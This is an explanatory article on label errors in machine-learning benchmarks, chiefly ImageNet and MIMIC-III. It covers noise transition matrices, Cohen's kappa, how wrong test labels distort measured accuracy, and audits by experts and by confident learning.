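# Label errors in ImageNet, MIMIC-III and other benchmark datasets

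## What counts as a label error and how it is measured

Label errors are mistakes in the answers attached to a dataset's examples, such as the label "pier" on a photograph of a suspension bridge, or a hospital billing record that leaves out a disease described in the doctors' notes. Most classification models learn from labelled training data, and researchers score them on separate labelled test data. Errors in the training labels can make a model learn something false, and errors in the test labels can make a correct prediction count as a mistake, or a mistake count as correct.

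Paid online workers labeled the photographs in ImageNet by checking them against the definition of a class. The diagnosis codes in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, come from a hospital's billing data.

### Labels, splits and the two datasets

A classification model takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's laboratory values, and returns one class from a fixed list. A label is the class a labeller has assigned to an example beforehand. Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, counts people, sensors, laboratory tests and other models as possible labellers. All of them sometimes go wrong. For example, people tire, sensors pick up interference, and test results can be inconclusive. The original label is the one the dataset's makers released. Label noise is any difference between the recorded labels and the labels the dataset's definitions call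 for.

Researchers divide labelled data into a training set, a validation set and a test set. A learning algorithm adjusts the model to fit the training set. They use the validation set to make choices while developing the model. For example, Ding, Pereira and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Label Noise on the Learning Based Models*, ran their neural networks through the training data 50 times and kept the version with the lowest loss on the validation set. The test set is used only to estimate how the finished model will do on new examples. Test accuracy is the number of test examples for which the predicted label equals the recorded one, divided by the number of test examples. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, gives that formula for clean test labels, but the calculation is the same when some labels are wrong.

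ImageNet-1k is the part of ImageNet used in a yearly competition from 2010 onward. From 2012 on, it had 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Each image has exactly one label, however many objects it shows. The organisers kept the test labels secret, and competitors sent their predictions to a server for scoring. Anyone scoring a model without the server therefore uses the validation set as the test set. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, also used the validation set when they searched ImageNet for wrong labels.

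The competition's winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). This measure is lenient because it counts a prediction as correct if the recorded label is among the model's five best guesses. Top-1 accuracy, the usual measure today, counts only the first guess. Still, once models miss only a few percent of images, a label error rate of a few percent is no longer negligible.

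MIMIC-III holds the records of patients in the critical care units of one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, between 2001 and 2012. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports 38,597 adult patients with 49,785 hospital admissions and 53,423 intensive care stays, plus 7,870 newborns. (The paper's text once calls the 53,423 stays "hospital admissions", but its patient table lists them as stays.) The records include roughly hourly vital signs, laboratory results, free-text notes, dates of death, and codes from ICD-9, the disease classification the hospital used for billing. A larger successor, MIMIC-IV, covers about 364,627 people, according to *M3*, a 2026 paper on querying clinical data with language models.

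ImageNet-1k gives each image one label, whereas MIMIC-III is a set of 26 linked tables, and researchers choose which field to treat as the label. Some use death in hospital, which occurred in 11.5% of adult admissions. Others use a diagnosis code or derive a label by applying a rule to several fields. The reliability of the labels therefore depends on the field as much as on the database.

### Four faults that are easy to confuse

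A wrong label names something that is not in the image or record. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), who relabelled the ImageNet validation set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, give the example of a photograph that shows a suspension bridge and a cliff but was originally labelled "pier".

An incomplete label correctly names one object in an image but omits others. Another photograph in the same set is labeled "computer mouse" and does contain a mouse, but it also contains a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a sweatshirt, all of which have their own ImageNet classes. If a model predicts "desk", the prediction is counted as wrong even though there is a desk in the photograph.

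An example is ambiguous when informed annotators cannot agree on one label. Non-experts may also disagree about an example that is not ambiguous. Northcutt and colleagues print an ImageNet picture originally labeled "eel", for which a model predicted "flatworm". They asked five online workers, who reached no majority, but a zoologist might have settled the question at once. A picture that is hard for non-experts can also have a wrong label. Volkov and colleagues found a photograph of a snake labeled "Saharan horned viper", a species that non-experts can hardly tell from the American sidewinder. A reverse image search led them to the website of a wildlife biologist based in Utah, and they corrected the label to "sidewinder".

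A missing field is a gap in the inputs, not a label error. Liu, Oberman and colleagues (2021), in *Quality control, data cleaning, imputation*, call a value missing only if someone could have measured it but nobody recorded it. A healthy patient's tumour size is not missing, because there is no tumour to measure. In MIMIC-III, they found variables with up to 96% of values missing.

A missing measurement can lead to a wrong label when software fills in a value. Johnson, Ghassemi and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*, mention bedside monitors that record a heart rate of 0 when they have no reading. If a researcher labels every patient with a heart rate below 40 "unstable", a patient with a disconnected sensor gets a wrong label. The review treats diagnosis codes as a separate problem. A code relating to diabetes may accurately copy the billing record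 but not be equivalent to a diagnosis of diabetes.

### Error rates and the transition matrix

A dataset's error rate is the share of its examples whose original label is wrong. An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it also counts incomplete labels. Volkov and colleagues' estimate of about 12% for ImageNet's validation set excludes incomplete labels.

A single percentage also hides which classes get mixed up. For that researchers use the noise transition matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of true class i has the recorded label j. Each row adds up to 1, and the diagonal holds the probabilities of a correct label. Here is an invented matrix for three classes:

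| True class | Recorded as tiger | Recorded as cheetah | Recorded as CD player |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiger | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Cheetah | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0 |
| CD player | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

If the classes are equally common, the error rate is (0.10 + 0.08 + 0) / 3, or 6%. If half the images show tigers and a quarter each show cheetahs and CD players, the same matrix gives 7%. Northcutt and colleagues include the class frequencies in the table, so its entries add up to 1 and the error rate is the sum of the off-diagonal entries. Readers should check the order of the indices, which varies between papers. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) puts the true class first, as here, while *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) puts it second.

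The invented matrix describes systematic noise, in which errors follow a pattern, such as big cats being recorded as other big cats. Random noise spreads errors evenly across the other classes. A matrix with 0.94 along the diagonal and 0.03 everywhere else also has a 6% error rate, but a tiger is as likely to be labelled a CD player as a cheetah. Ding and colleagues link random noise to tired annotators, who occasionally mislabel any class, and systematic noise to annotators who have misunderstood a definition and repeatedly mislabel the same class.

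The difference between random and systematic errors matters because a model can learn a systematic pattern. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) estimates the effect for one text classifier. With 3.5% random noise, accuracy falls by an estimated 0.1 percentage points, compared with about 1.3 points when the same share of errors is between easily confused options. Both numbers are interpolated from training runs at other noise levels, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the gap is wide. Real datasets seem to have the more harmful kind of error. After online workers checked the suspected errors in ten well-known datasets, Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the noise was primarily systematic.

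Most work uses a transition matrix, which gives every photograph of a tiger the same chance of a wrong label, whether the animal is in clear view or blurred behind a bush. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) also lets the probability depend on the individual example, which is closer to how people make mistakes but much harder to estimate.

### Agreement between annotators

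Auditors rarely have the truth at hand to compare labels with. What they can often get is two people's labels for the same examples, and so they measure agreement. Raw agreement flatters the annotators, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clinicians each read the same 100 patient records and decide whether the patient had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

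| | Second clinician: sepsis | Second clinician: no sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First clinician: sepsis | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| First clinician: no sepsis | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The clinicians agree on 20 + 65 = 85 records, so observed agreement is 0.85. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each clinician kept the same totals but assigned verdicts at random, as *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains. Both would then say "sepsis" with probability 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 and "no sepsis" with probability 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525, for a total of 0.60. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625, which means the clinicians achieved a little under two thirds of the agreement possible beyond chance.

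A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Ding and colleagues report a kappa of 0.87 for five annotators who judged the quality of the same 100 pulse recordings.

The correction for chance lowers the score more when a condition is rare. If the four cells are changed to 5, 5, 10 and 80, the clinicians still agree on 85 records, but chance agreement rises to 0.78 and kappa drops to 0.32. The result also depends on how chance agreement is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for researchers, lists several definitions, including one in which each observer tosses a fair coin. That definition sets chance agreement at 0.5 and would raise the first table's value from 0.625 to 0.70.

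Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to larger groups of annotators, such as a panel of intensive-care consultants. Observed agreement is the average over all pairs of annotators, and chance agreement is calculated from how often the whole group uses each category.

Measures of agreement between annotators are not error rates. Two non-experts who both label a sidewinder as a horned viper agree perfectly, but both are wrong. Disagreement is more informative because, if only one label can be correct, at least one of the two annotators has made a mistake.

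### Measured accuracy and true accuracy

How far do wrong test labels distort a model's score? The simplest case has two classes, and label errors that are independent of the model's errors. Call the model's true accuracy A and the error rate of the test labels e. The model's answer matches the recorded label in two situations. Either the model and the label are both right, which happens with probability A(1 − e), or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − A)e. In the latter case they match because there is only one wrong class to choose. So

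measured accuracy = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e

If a two-class test set has a fraction e of wrong labels, and those errors are independent of the model's, a model with true accuracy A has a measured accuracy of A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e. With e = 0.06, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 89.6%, and a perfect model scores 94%. With 1,000 classes and random label errors, the second term is close to zero because an incorrect prediction rarely matches an incorrect label.

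The distortion is worst for good models. Cormack and Kołcz (2009) encountered this with spam filters, where labels from user feedback were wrong more often than the best filters. If a filter misclassifies 1% of messages and 3% of the labels are wrong, the formula gives a measured error of 3.9%, about three quarters of which comes from the labels.

Comparisons between models are more robust to label errors. Under the same independence assumption, *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) shows that label errors multiply the expected gap between two models by 1 − 2e. With 6% wrong labels, a true lead of 2 points becomes a measured lead of 1.76 points. The better model still scores higher on average, but confirming its lead takes more test examples.

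All this assumes that label errors and model errors are independent, and there are good reasons to doubt that. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) treats the dependent case separately. A blurred photograph can mislead both the annotator and the model. More troubling, training and test labels often come from the same process and contain the same systematic noise. One ImageNet test image shows a black stork labeled "white stork". If the training set has many black storks under that label, the model learns to predict "white stork" for them, and its mistake on the test image is counted as correct. Northcutt and colleagues found that large models such as NASNet reproduced systematic label errors more than small ones such as ResNet-18 did.

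A small change to the derivation shows what happens then. Let r be the share of wrongly labelled test examples on which the model gives the same wrong answer as the label. On these the model gains undeserved credit, and on the remaining 1 − r it loses credit that it deserved. Therefore

measured accuracy = A + e(2r − 1)

Under independence, r = 1 − A, which is 0.05 for the model above and gives the same score of 89.6%. If the model has instead learned 80% of the errors (r = 0.8), the wrong labels raise its score to 98.6%, although its true accuracy is still 95%. Wrong labels can also reverse a ranking. A model with a true accuracy of 93% and r = 0.7 would score 95.4%, while the 95% model that had learned none of the errors scored 89.6%. Dorner and Hardt accept that such reversals can happen when label noise favours the worse model, but consider this unusual.

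The error rate alone is therefore not enough to correct a score. If 6% of labels are wrong and a two-class model has a measured accuracy of 90%, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 84%, if its predictions match every wrong label, to 96%, if they match none.

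## How ImageNet's labels were made and what is wrong with them

ImageNet's makers took its classes from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English, and collected candidate photographs for each class with web searches. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to remove the photographs that did not fit. Each photograph came with a proposed label, the class whose search had found it, and the workers could only accept or reject that label.

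This was a sensible way to label millions of images, since untrained people cannot keep 1,000 classes in mind. The labels also looked accurate when Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 images from the competition's test set by hand and found 5 errors, or 0.3%. That is far below the 12% that Volkov and colleagues estimated for the validation set, even though the organisers had split the validation and test images at random from one pool. Perhaps the early checkers looked at each photograph next to its label and judged whether the label was plausible. Later experiments showed that people who check labels this way accept a great many of them.

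### Classes from a dictionary

WordNet groups words that share a meaning into a "synset" with a single definition. A word with two meanings appears in two synsets, so ImageNet has one "crane" class for the bird and another for the machine. For the first competition, in 2010, the organisers picked synsets at random from those ImageNet then covered, and removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they changed 321 of the classes, dropping ones such as "New Zealand beach" because competitors now had to mark where the object was in the image. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds, and the list has stayed the same since.

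Russakovsky and colleagues write that the 1,000 classes do not overlap. By this they mean that no class is an ancestor of another in WordNet's hierarchy, in the way that "dog" is an ancestor of "whippet". Classes on different branches can still describe the same object. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, identified 151 classes with problems of this kind and sorted them into 48 groups. They distinguish four relationships:

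| Relationship | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Near-synonyms | Laptop and notebook computer; sunglass and sunglasses |
| One class is a special case of the other | Bathtub and tub; African elephant and tusker |
| One object is part of the other | Car wheel and sports car; space bar and computer keyboard |
| The objects mostly occur together | Sea anemone and anemone fish; microphone and stage |

WordNet defines a laptop as a portable computer "small enough to use in your lap" and a notebook as "a small compact portable computer". Nobody could use these definitions to tell the two apart in a photograph. Kisel and colleagues classified the images with OpenCLIP, a model that matches photographs to class names, without training it on ImageNet's labels. Of the training images labelled "laptop", OpenCLIP classified 44.6% as notebooks and 35.8% as laptops.

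WordNet defines "sunglass" as a convex lens for starting fires, but ImageNet's "sunglass" class is full of photographs of sunglasses, just like its "sunglasses" class. These labels are wrong by WordNet's definition, although hardly anyone would object to them. The label "sports car" is usually correct but incomplete, because most photographs of sports cars also show wheels, and ImageNet has a separate "car wheel" class.

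OpenCLIP's accuracy on the validation set was 73.5% for the 151 problematic classes and 86.6% for the others. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of overlap, because Kisel and colleagues looked for their groups among classes on which another model did badly.

One remedy is to change the scoring and leave the labels alone. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) treats laptop and notebook as the same class. For special cases it uses a one-way rule that accepts "tub" for a photograph labelled "bathtub" but does not automatically accept "bathtub" for one labelled "tub".

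### Photographs from search queries

For each class, ImageNet's makers queried several image search engines with all the synonyms in the synset. Each query returned at most a few hundred to a thousand images, so the makers added words from the parent synsets, as in "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The competition's training images came directly from ImageNet. The organisers collected the validation and test images separately, using the same method.

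Such a query tends to return images of whatever people call by that name, which may not match WordNet's definition. The best-known example is the class "tiger cat". WordNet's definition is "a cat having a striped coat", which describes a domestic cat. But people also use the name for small wild cats of Central and South America, and the query contains the word "tiger". Kisel and colleagues found domestic cats, wild cats and tigers in the class.

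OpenCLIP classified 23.8% of the "tiger cat" training images as tigers, which have their own ImageNet class. This estimate is probably close to what a human count would find, because the model also classified 99.2% of the images in the tiger class as tigers and almost none of the tabby cats. It classified another 57.2% of the "tiger cat" images as "tabby", ImageNet's other class for patterned domestic cats, and only 6.9% as "tiger cat".

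For some classes, almost all the images the searches found showed something other than the intended meaning. Volkov and colleagues found that the class "ear, spike, capitulum", which WordNet defines as the grain-bearing spike of a cereal plant, consists overwhelmingly of photographs of corn on the cob and other forms of maize. They decided to rename such classes rather than discard the images.

The query also settles which object gets the label when a photograph shows several. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, found that 87% of the images in the class "desktop computer" also show a monitor and 78% a keyboard, both of which have their own classes. Someone who knew every correct label for these images, but had to pick one at random, would match the original label only about 30% of the time. (Many models do better, because they have learned the habits of the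 labelling process.)

### One label at a time

The workers saw a grid of candidate photographs with the definition of one class and a link to Wikipedia. They selected every photograph that contained an object of that class, and were instructed to ignore clutter and other objects. Because workers make mistakes, ImageNet's makers collected several votes per photograph. For each class, at least ten workers voted on an initial sample, and the makers used those votes to work out how much agreement to require for the rest. A photograph might need five votes to be labelled a Burmese cat but far fewer to be labelled a cat.

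Repeated voting guards well against carelessness, but not against mistakes that most workers make. Beyer and colleagues show a feather boa labelled "quill" and a school bus labelled "passenger car". Both labels seem reasonable to someone who doesn't know that ImageNet also has classes for feather boas and school buses, and the workers did not know what the other classes were. It was also unreasonable to expect them to tell apart ImageNet's 24 breeds of terrier.

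In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) measured how readily workers confirm a proposed label. They took 10,000 validation images, ten from each class, and gathered about 14 possible labels for each image. These were the original label and the top five predictions from each of ten models, many of which coincided. They then repeated the original task for each label, with nine workers viewing each grid of 48 images and selecting those that contained the named object.

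For nearly 40% of the images, the workers selected some other label at least as often as the original one. For more than 70%, another label got at least half as many votes as the original. An image of a terrier with a football has two correct labels, and the workers were right to accept both, so neither number is an error rate. But the workers often accepted several labels, sometimes as many as ten, even when they saw only one object in the image. These labels can't all have been correct, so a worker's approval was weak evidence that a proposed label was right.

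This experiment may be statistically biased against the original labels. ImageNet contains only images whose labels did well in the first vote, some of them by chance, so a second vote will tend to give those labels a lower score even if nothing is wrong with them. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recalculated the results with five workers per image instead of nine. That should make the bias worse, but the results barely changed.

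In a second experiment, new workers saw the plausible labels for an image side by side, chose one label for each distinct object and identified the main object. The experiment covered the 6,761 images that had at least one plausible alternative to the original label. The workers settled on far fewer labels per object than before, so much of the earlier confusion came from the form of the question and not just from the workers' lack of expertise.

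The second experiment also shows how arbitrary the choice of object was. Tsipras and colleagues counted 2,156 images, out of 10,000, with objects from more than one class. In 650 of these (about 30%), most workers named a different main object from the one in the original label. In the class "pickelhaube" (a spiked German helmet), for example, workers often chose the military uniform as the main object. In such cases the original label is incomplete but not wrong.

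Clear mistakes were much rarer by this method. For 150 of the 10,000 images, no worker selected the original label. However, the method misses any wrong label that even one worker accepts, and non-experts accept labels for things that look similar, so finding the remaining errors takes people who know the subject.

### What zoologists found

Wild animals make up 269 of the 1,000 classes. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, recruited 20 experts to check the 13,450 validation images in these classes. All had at least graduate-level training in the relevant group of animals. One to three experts, depending on the group, judged each image independently, and the majority decided. They agreed fairly well, averaging 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance agreement.

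The experts found 12.3% of the labels wrong. If anything this is an underestimate, because Luccioni and Rolnick resolved ties in favour of the original label. The rate ranged from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles, and in 16 classes at least half the labels were wrong. Classes that name a single species did worse than broader ones, at 15.5% against 9.2%. In the classes below, most of the errors follow a pattern:

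| Class | Wrong labels | What most of the wrongly labelled images show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-footed ferret | 98% | Domestic ferrets |
| Kit fox | 92% | Young foxes of other species |
| Goldfinch (the Eurasian species) | 90% | American goldfinches |
| Centipede | 60% | Millipedes and furry caterpillars |
| Leaf beetle | 52% | Other beetles, sitting on leaves |
| Crane (the bird) | 22% | Herons and egrets |

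The causes differ. The kit fox is a species, but "kit" also means any young fox. Black-footed ferrets are endangered and nocturnal, so a search for them mostly finds pet ferrets photographed indoors, which the workers then approved. (*Bugs in the Data* reports in its text that 2 of the 50 ferret images are correct, but the 98% error rate in its table implies only one, which is also what Kisel and colleagues found.) The American goldfinches point to a geographical bias in the searches. Of the wrongly labelled birds, 71% belong to species found in the United States.

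These errors are systematic. The experts also judged 11.5% of the wildlife classes unclear and found that 11.9% overlap with another class. For example, "meerkat" and "mongoose" are separate classes, although a meerkat is a mongoose.

Kisel and colleagues examined four classes from the weasel family more closely with the help of an expert. They report that the label was correct for 44% of the "weasel" images, 68% of "mink", 32% of "polecat" and 2% of "black-footed ferret". Some of the remaining images are ambiguous rather than clearly mislabeled. In the mink class, the expert considered 30% of the images ambiguous because the animal was too far away or its distinguishing features were hidden, which leaves 2% with a clearly wrong label. Clear errors are much more common in the polecat and black-footed ferret classes, where 40% and 80% of the images, respectively, show domestic ferrets, which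 have no ImageNet class.

The figure for weasels depends on how "weasel" is defined. WordNet's definition, a small carnivorous mammal with short legs and a long body and neck, fits all four classes. In American English the word can cover the whole family, including otters and badgers, while in Britain it usually means one species and a few close relatives. The expert found polecats, domestic ferrets, minks, otters and badgers among the images labeled "weasel", and all of these labels would be correct under the broadest definition.

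Vasudevan and colleagues avoided the question by merging the four classes for scoring. Kisel's group also avoided it when they later relabelled 625 classes for *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026). They left out most wild animals because experience had shown that they were extremely hard to annotate.

### The same photograph in two classes

Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 of the 50,000 validation images (1.6%) are pixel-for-pixel copies of training images. Earlier researchers had noticed the duplicates, but not that the two copies always have different labels. Evidently ImageNet's makers removed duplicates within each class but not across classes. Probably each of these photographs turned up in the searches for two classes, and two groups of workers each approved the label they were shown.

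When a photograph has two different labels, at least one is wrong or incomplete, unless the classes are synonyms. Vasudevan and colleagues had lists of all acceptable labels for some of the validation images, so they checked the labels on 331 of the training copies and found 219 (66%) acceptable. Most of these duplicates therefore seem to show several objects, or one object that fits two classes, while a minority have a wrong training label.

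Two groups tested the effect of removing the duplicates. Vasudevan and colleagues deleted the copies from the training set and retrained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and ViT-3B, a much larger model that had first been trained on Google's own image collection. Kisel and colleagues instead deleted the duplicated images from the validation set and rescored two existing models, OpenCLIP and EfficientNetV2, without retraining them.

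| Model | Duplicates removed from | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | Training set | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| ViT-3B | Training set | 89.5% | 89.4% |
| OpenCLIP | Validation set | 84.61% | 85.27% |
| EfficientNetV2 | Validation set | 85.56% | 86.51% |

Retraining made no real difference to overall accuracy, which is unsurprising because the deleted copies were only 831 of 1.28 million images. On the duplicated images themselves, however, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 26.9% to 40.2% and ViT-3B's from 42.5% to 45.1%. Contradictory labels had trained the models, ResNet-50 in particular, to give answers that don't match the validation labels.

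The gains in the second experiment are easier to explain, because the models' predictions usually didn't match the labels of the images that were removed. The change in scores implies that EfficientNetV2 matched the validation label on about 27% of these 797 images and OpenCLIP on about 44%. OpenCLIP had not learned ImageNet's training labels, which may be why it did better on them. A gain of almost a percentage point is large for removing 1.6% of the images, and it is as large as many differences researchers report between good models.

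Kisel and colleagues also found 29 pairs of identical images within the validation set, again with a different label for each copy. Near duplicates, such as cropped versions or two photographs of the same dam, mostly had the same label, and removing them changed the scores by only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

### Kayaks in the canoe class

Kisel and colleagues report that all 50 validation images labelled "canoe" show kayaks. The training images in the class mostly show canoes, but many show kayaks and other boats. ImageNet has no kayak class, so the mislabelled images can't be corrected by moving them to another existing class. When the researchers gave OpenCLIP the class name "kayak" instead of "canoe", its accuracy on the validation images rose from 48% to 100%.

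The "planetarium" class has correct labels but a similar mismatch. 34 of its 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires, whereas the training images show many different planetariums. The organisers collected the validation images up to three years after the training images, so the same queries may well have returned different photographs.

This affects how far an audit's findings generalise, since most audits cover only the validation set. Tsipras and colleagues argue that studying the validation set is enough to understand ImageNet's systematic faults, because its makers used the same procedure for the training set. That is reasonable for the kinds of fault, since both sets have tigers among the "tiger cats", but not for the error rates of individual classes. An auditor who looked only at the validation set would conclude that every "canoe" label in ImageNet is wrong, when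 most of those in the training set are right.

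## An algorithmic search for label errors in ten test sets

In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues searched ten popular datasets for label errors. Checking every label by hand is slow (ImageNet's validation set alone has 50,000 images), so they had an algorithm pick out suspicious labels and paid people to check only those. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, and 5.8% in ImageNet. The search found thousands of errors but missed even more. After reviewing some of the images the algorithm had not flagged, the researchers raised their estimate for ImageNet to about 20%.

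### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) introduced the algorithm in *Confident Learning*. The algorithm needs only the recorded labels and a model's predicted probability of each class for every example. If a model is fairly sure that a photograph labelled "rabbit" shows a hare, the label may be wrong. Deciding how sure the model must be is hard, because models tend to be more confident about some classes than others.

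The probabilities have to be out-of-sample, meaning that each comes from a model that was not trained on the example in question. Researchers usually get them by cross-validation. They split the data into, say, four parts, train a model on three, use it to predict the fourth, and repeat until they have predictions for every part. Otherwise, a neural network can memorise the wrong labels. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained an image classifier on small photographs, 40% of which online workers had mislabelled. After 40 passes through the data, the classifier's predictions matched 99% of the wrong labels, so comparing predictions with labels exposed only about 1% of them.

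Here is an invented example with ten photographs:

| Label | Probability of hare | Probability of rabbit | Counted as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hare | 0.95 | 0.05 | Hare |
| Hare | 0.95 | 0.05 | Hare |
| Hare | 0.90 | 0.10 | Hare |
| Hare | 0.80 | 0.20 | Hare |
| Hare | 0.15 | 0.85 | Rabbit |
| Rabbit | 0.15 | 0.85 | Rabbit |
| Rabbit | 0.25 | 0.75 | Rabbit |
| Rabbit | 0.35 | 0.65 | Rabbit |
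| Rabbit | 0.60 | 0.40 | Neither |
| Rabbit | 0.90 | 0.10 | Hare |

The algorithm first sets a threshold for each class, equal to the model's mean confidence in that class over the examples given that label. For hares this is (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.15) / 5 = 0.75. For rabbits it is 0.55, because the model's confidence is lower on average for examples labeled as rabbits.

It then counts a photograph as a hare if the probability of "hare" is at least 0.75, and as a rabbit if the probability of "rabbit" is at least 0.55. (When an example reaches more than one threshold, the class with the highest probability wins.) The ninth photograph reaches neither threshold. The model's best guess for it is "hare", so a simple comparison of guesses and labels would have flagged it, but a probability of 0.60 is weak evidence from a model that is usually much surer about hares. The counts form a table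 that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang call the confident joint:

| | Counted as hare | Counted as rabbit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled hare | 4 | 1 |
| Labelled rabbit | 1 | 3 |

Five photographs have the label "rabbit", but the second row adds up to only 4, so the algorithm scales that row up to 1.25 and 3.75. It then divides every cell by ten to estimate the joint distribution of recorded and true labels, which gives 0.40 and 0.10 in the first row and 0.125 and 0.375 in the second. The off-diagonal cells add up to an estimated error rate of 22.5%, or about two photographs in ten.

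The algorithm picks the two photographs with the lowest margins, where the margin is the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other class. The last photograph has the lowest margin, at 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80, and the fifth has the next lowest, at −0.70, so the algorithm flags both as suspected label errors. It does not flag the ninth, which has a margin of −0.20.

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang proved that, under certain conditions, the thresholds pick out all the wrong labels and no others. These conditions include that no error in a predicted probability is large enough to move it across a threshold, and that each label is more common among the true members of its class than among the members of any other class. They also tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after deliberately switching 20% of the labels. The method found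 86–88% of the switched labels, and 67–70% of the labels it flagged had been switched.

### The audit of ten datasets

For their 2021 audit, Northcutt and colleagues chose ten of the most cited datasets on a Wikipedia list: six of images, three of text and one of audio. If a dataset had no separate test set, they searched the whole dataset for label errors.

Five Mechanical Turk workers then looked at each flagged example. They saw it beside typical examples of two classes, the recorded one and the one the algorithm proposed, and could choose the first, the second, both or neither. This is a better question than the one ImageNet's original workers answered, since they could only accept or reject a single label. The researchers counted an error if fewer than three workers chose the recorded label. For the two largest datasets, the workers checked only a random sample of the flagged examples,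 and the researchers extrapolated from it. The checking cost $1,623 in total.

| Dataset | Contents | Examples | Flagged | Confirmed | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs, 256 classes | 29,780 | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
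| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Doodles | 50,426,266 | 6,825,383 | 1,870 of 2,500 checked | 10.12% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Forum posts, by forum | 7,532 | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB | Film reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews, by star rating | 9,996,437 | 533,249 | 732 of 1,000 checked | 3.90% |
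| AudioSet | Ten-second sound clips | 20,371 | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

QuickDraw's error rate is high because its labels record what players of an online game were told to draw, even if they drew something else. One drawing labeled "tiger" is plainly an eye. MNIST's labels also come from instructions, but its error rate is lower because copying a digit is much easier than drawing a tiger.

On average across the datasets, about half the flagged labels were correct. The proportion ranged from 32 out of 307 in AudioSet to 85 out of 100 in MNIST. Human checking is therefore essential. Without it, ImageNet's estimated error rate would have been 10.9%.

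The confirmed errors are also a mixed group, because the three-of-five rule counts incomplete labels and ambiguous examples as errors too. For ImageNet, a majority of workers preferred the proposed label in 1,428 cases, saw both classes in 597 and saw neither in 293. In the remaining 598 they reached no majority. So a majority rejected the original label outright in 1,721 cases, or 3.4% of the validation set. (Correcting the labels left the ranking of 34 published models largely unchanged.)

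For 552 of the 725 errors in IMDB, the workers reached no majority. The dataset's labels come from the reviewers' own scores, with 4 or less out of 10 counting as negative and 7 or more as positive, but the workers had to infer the verdict from the text. Readers might disagree about a lukewarm review, so the 2.9% error rate reflects ambiguity more than mistakes.

### The expert review

These error rates are lower bounds, because nobody had checked the labels that the algorithm did not flag. For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues then reviewed one flagged and one unflagged image from each class. The algorithm had flagged nothing in 66 classes, so they reviewed 1,934 images in total.

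The "experts" were the three researchers and an experienced data labeller. They were not zoologists, but they looked up unfamiliar classes and spent an average of 67 seconds on each image, compared with the workers' 5 seconds. They did not know which images the algorithm had flagged. At least two of them judged each image independently. They agreed on 77% of the images and settled the other 438 by discussion.

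| Verdict | Flagged images | Unflagged images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original label correct | 58.7% | 84.0% |
| Faulty, in total | 41.4% | 16.0% |
| Correctable: the proposed label is right | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Multi-label: both labels are right | 13.1% | 9.1% |
| Neither label is right | 10.6% | 3.7% |

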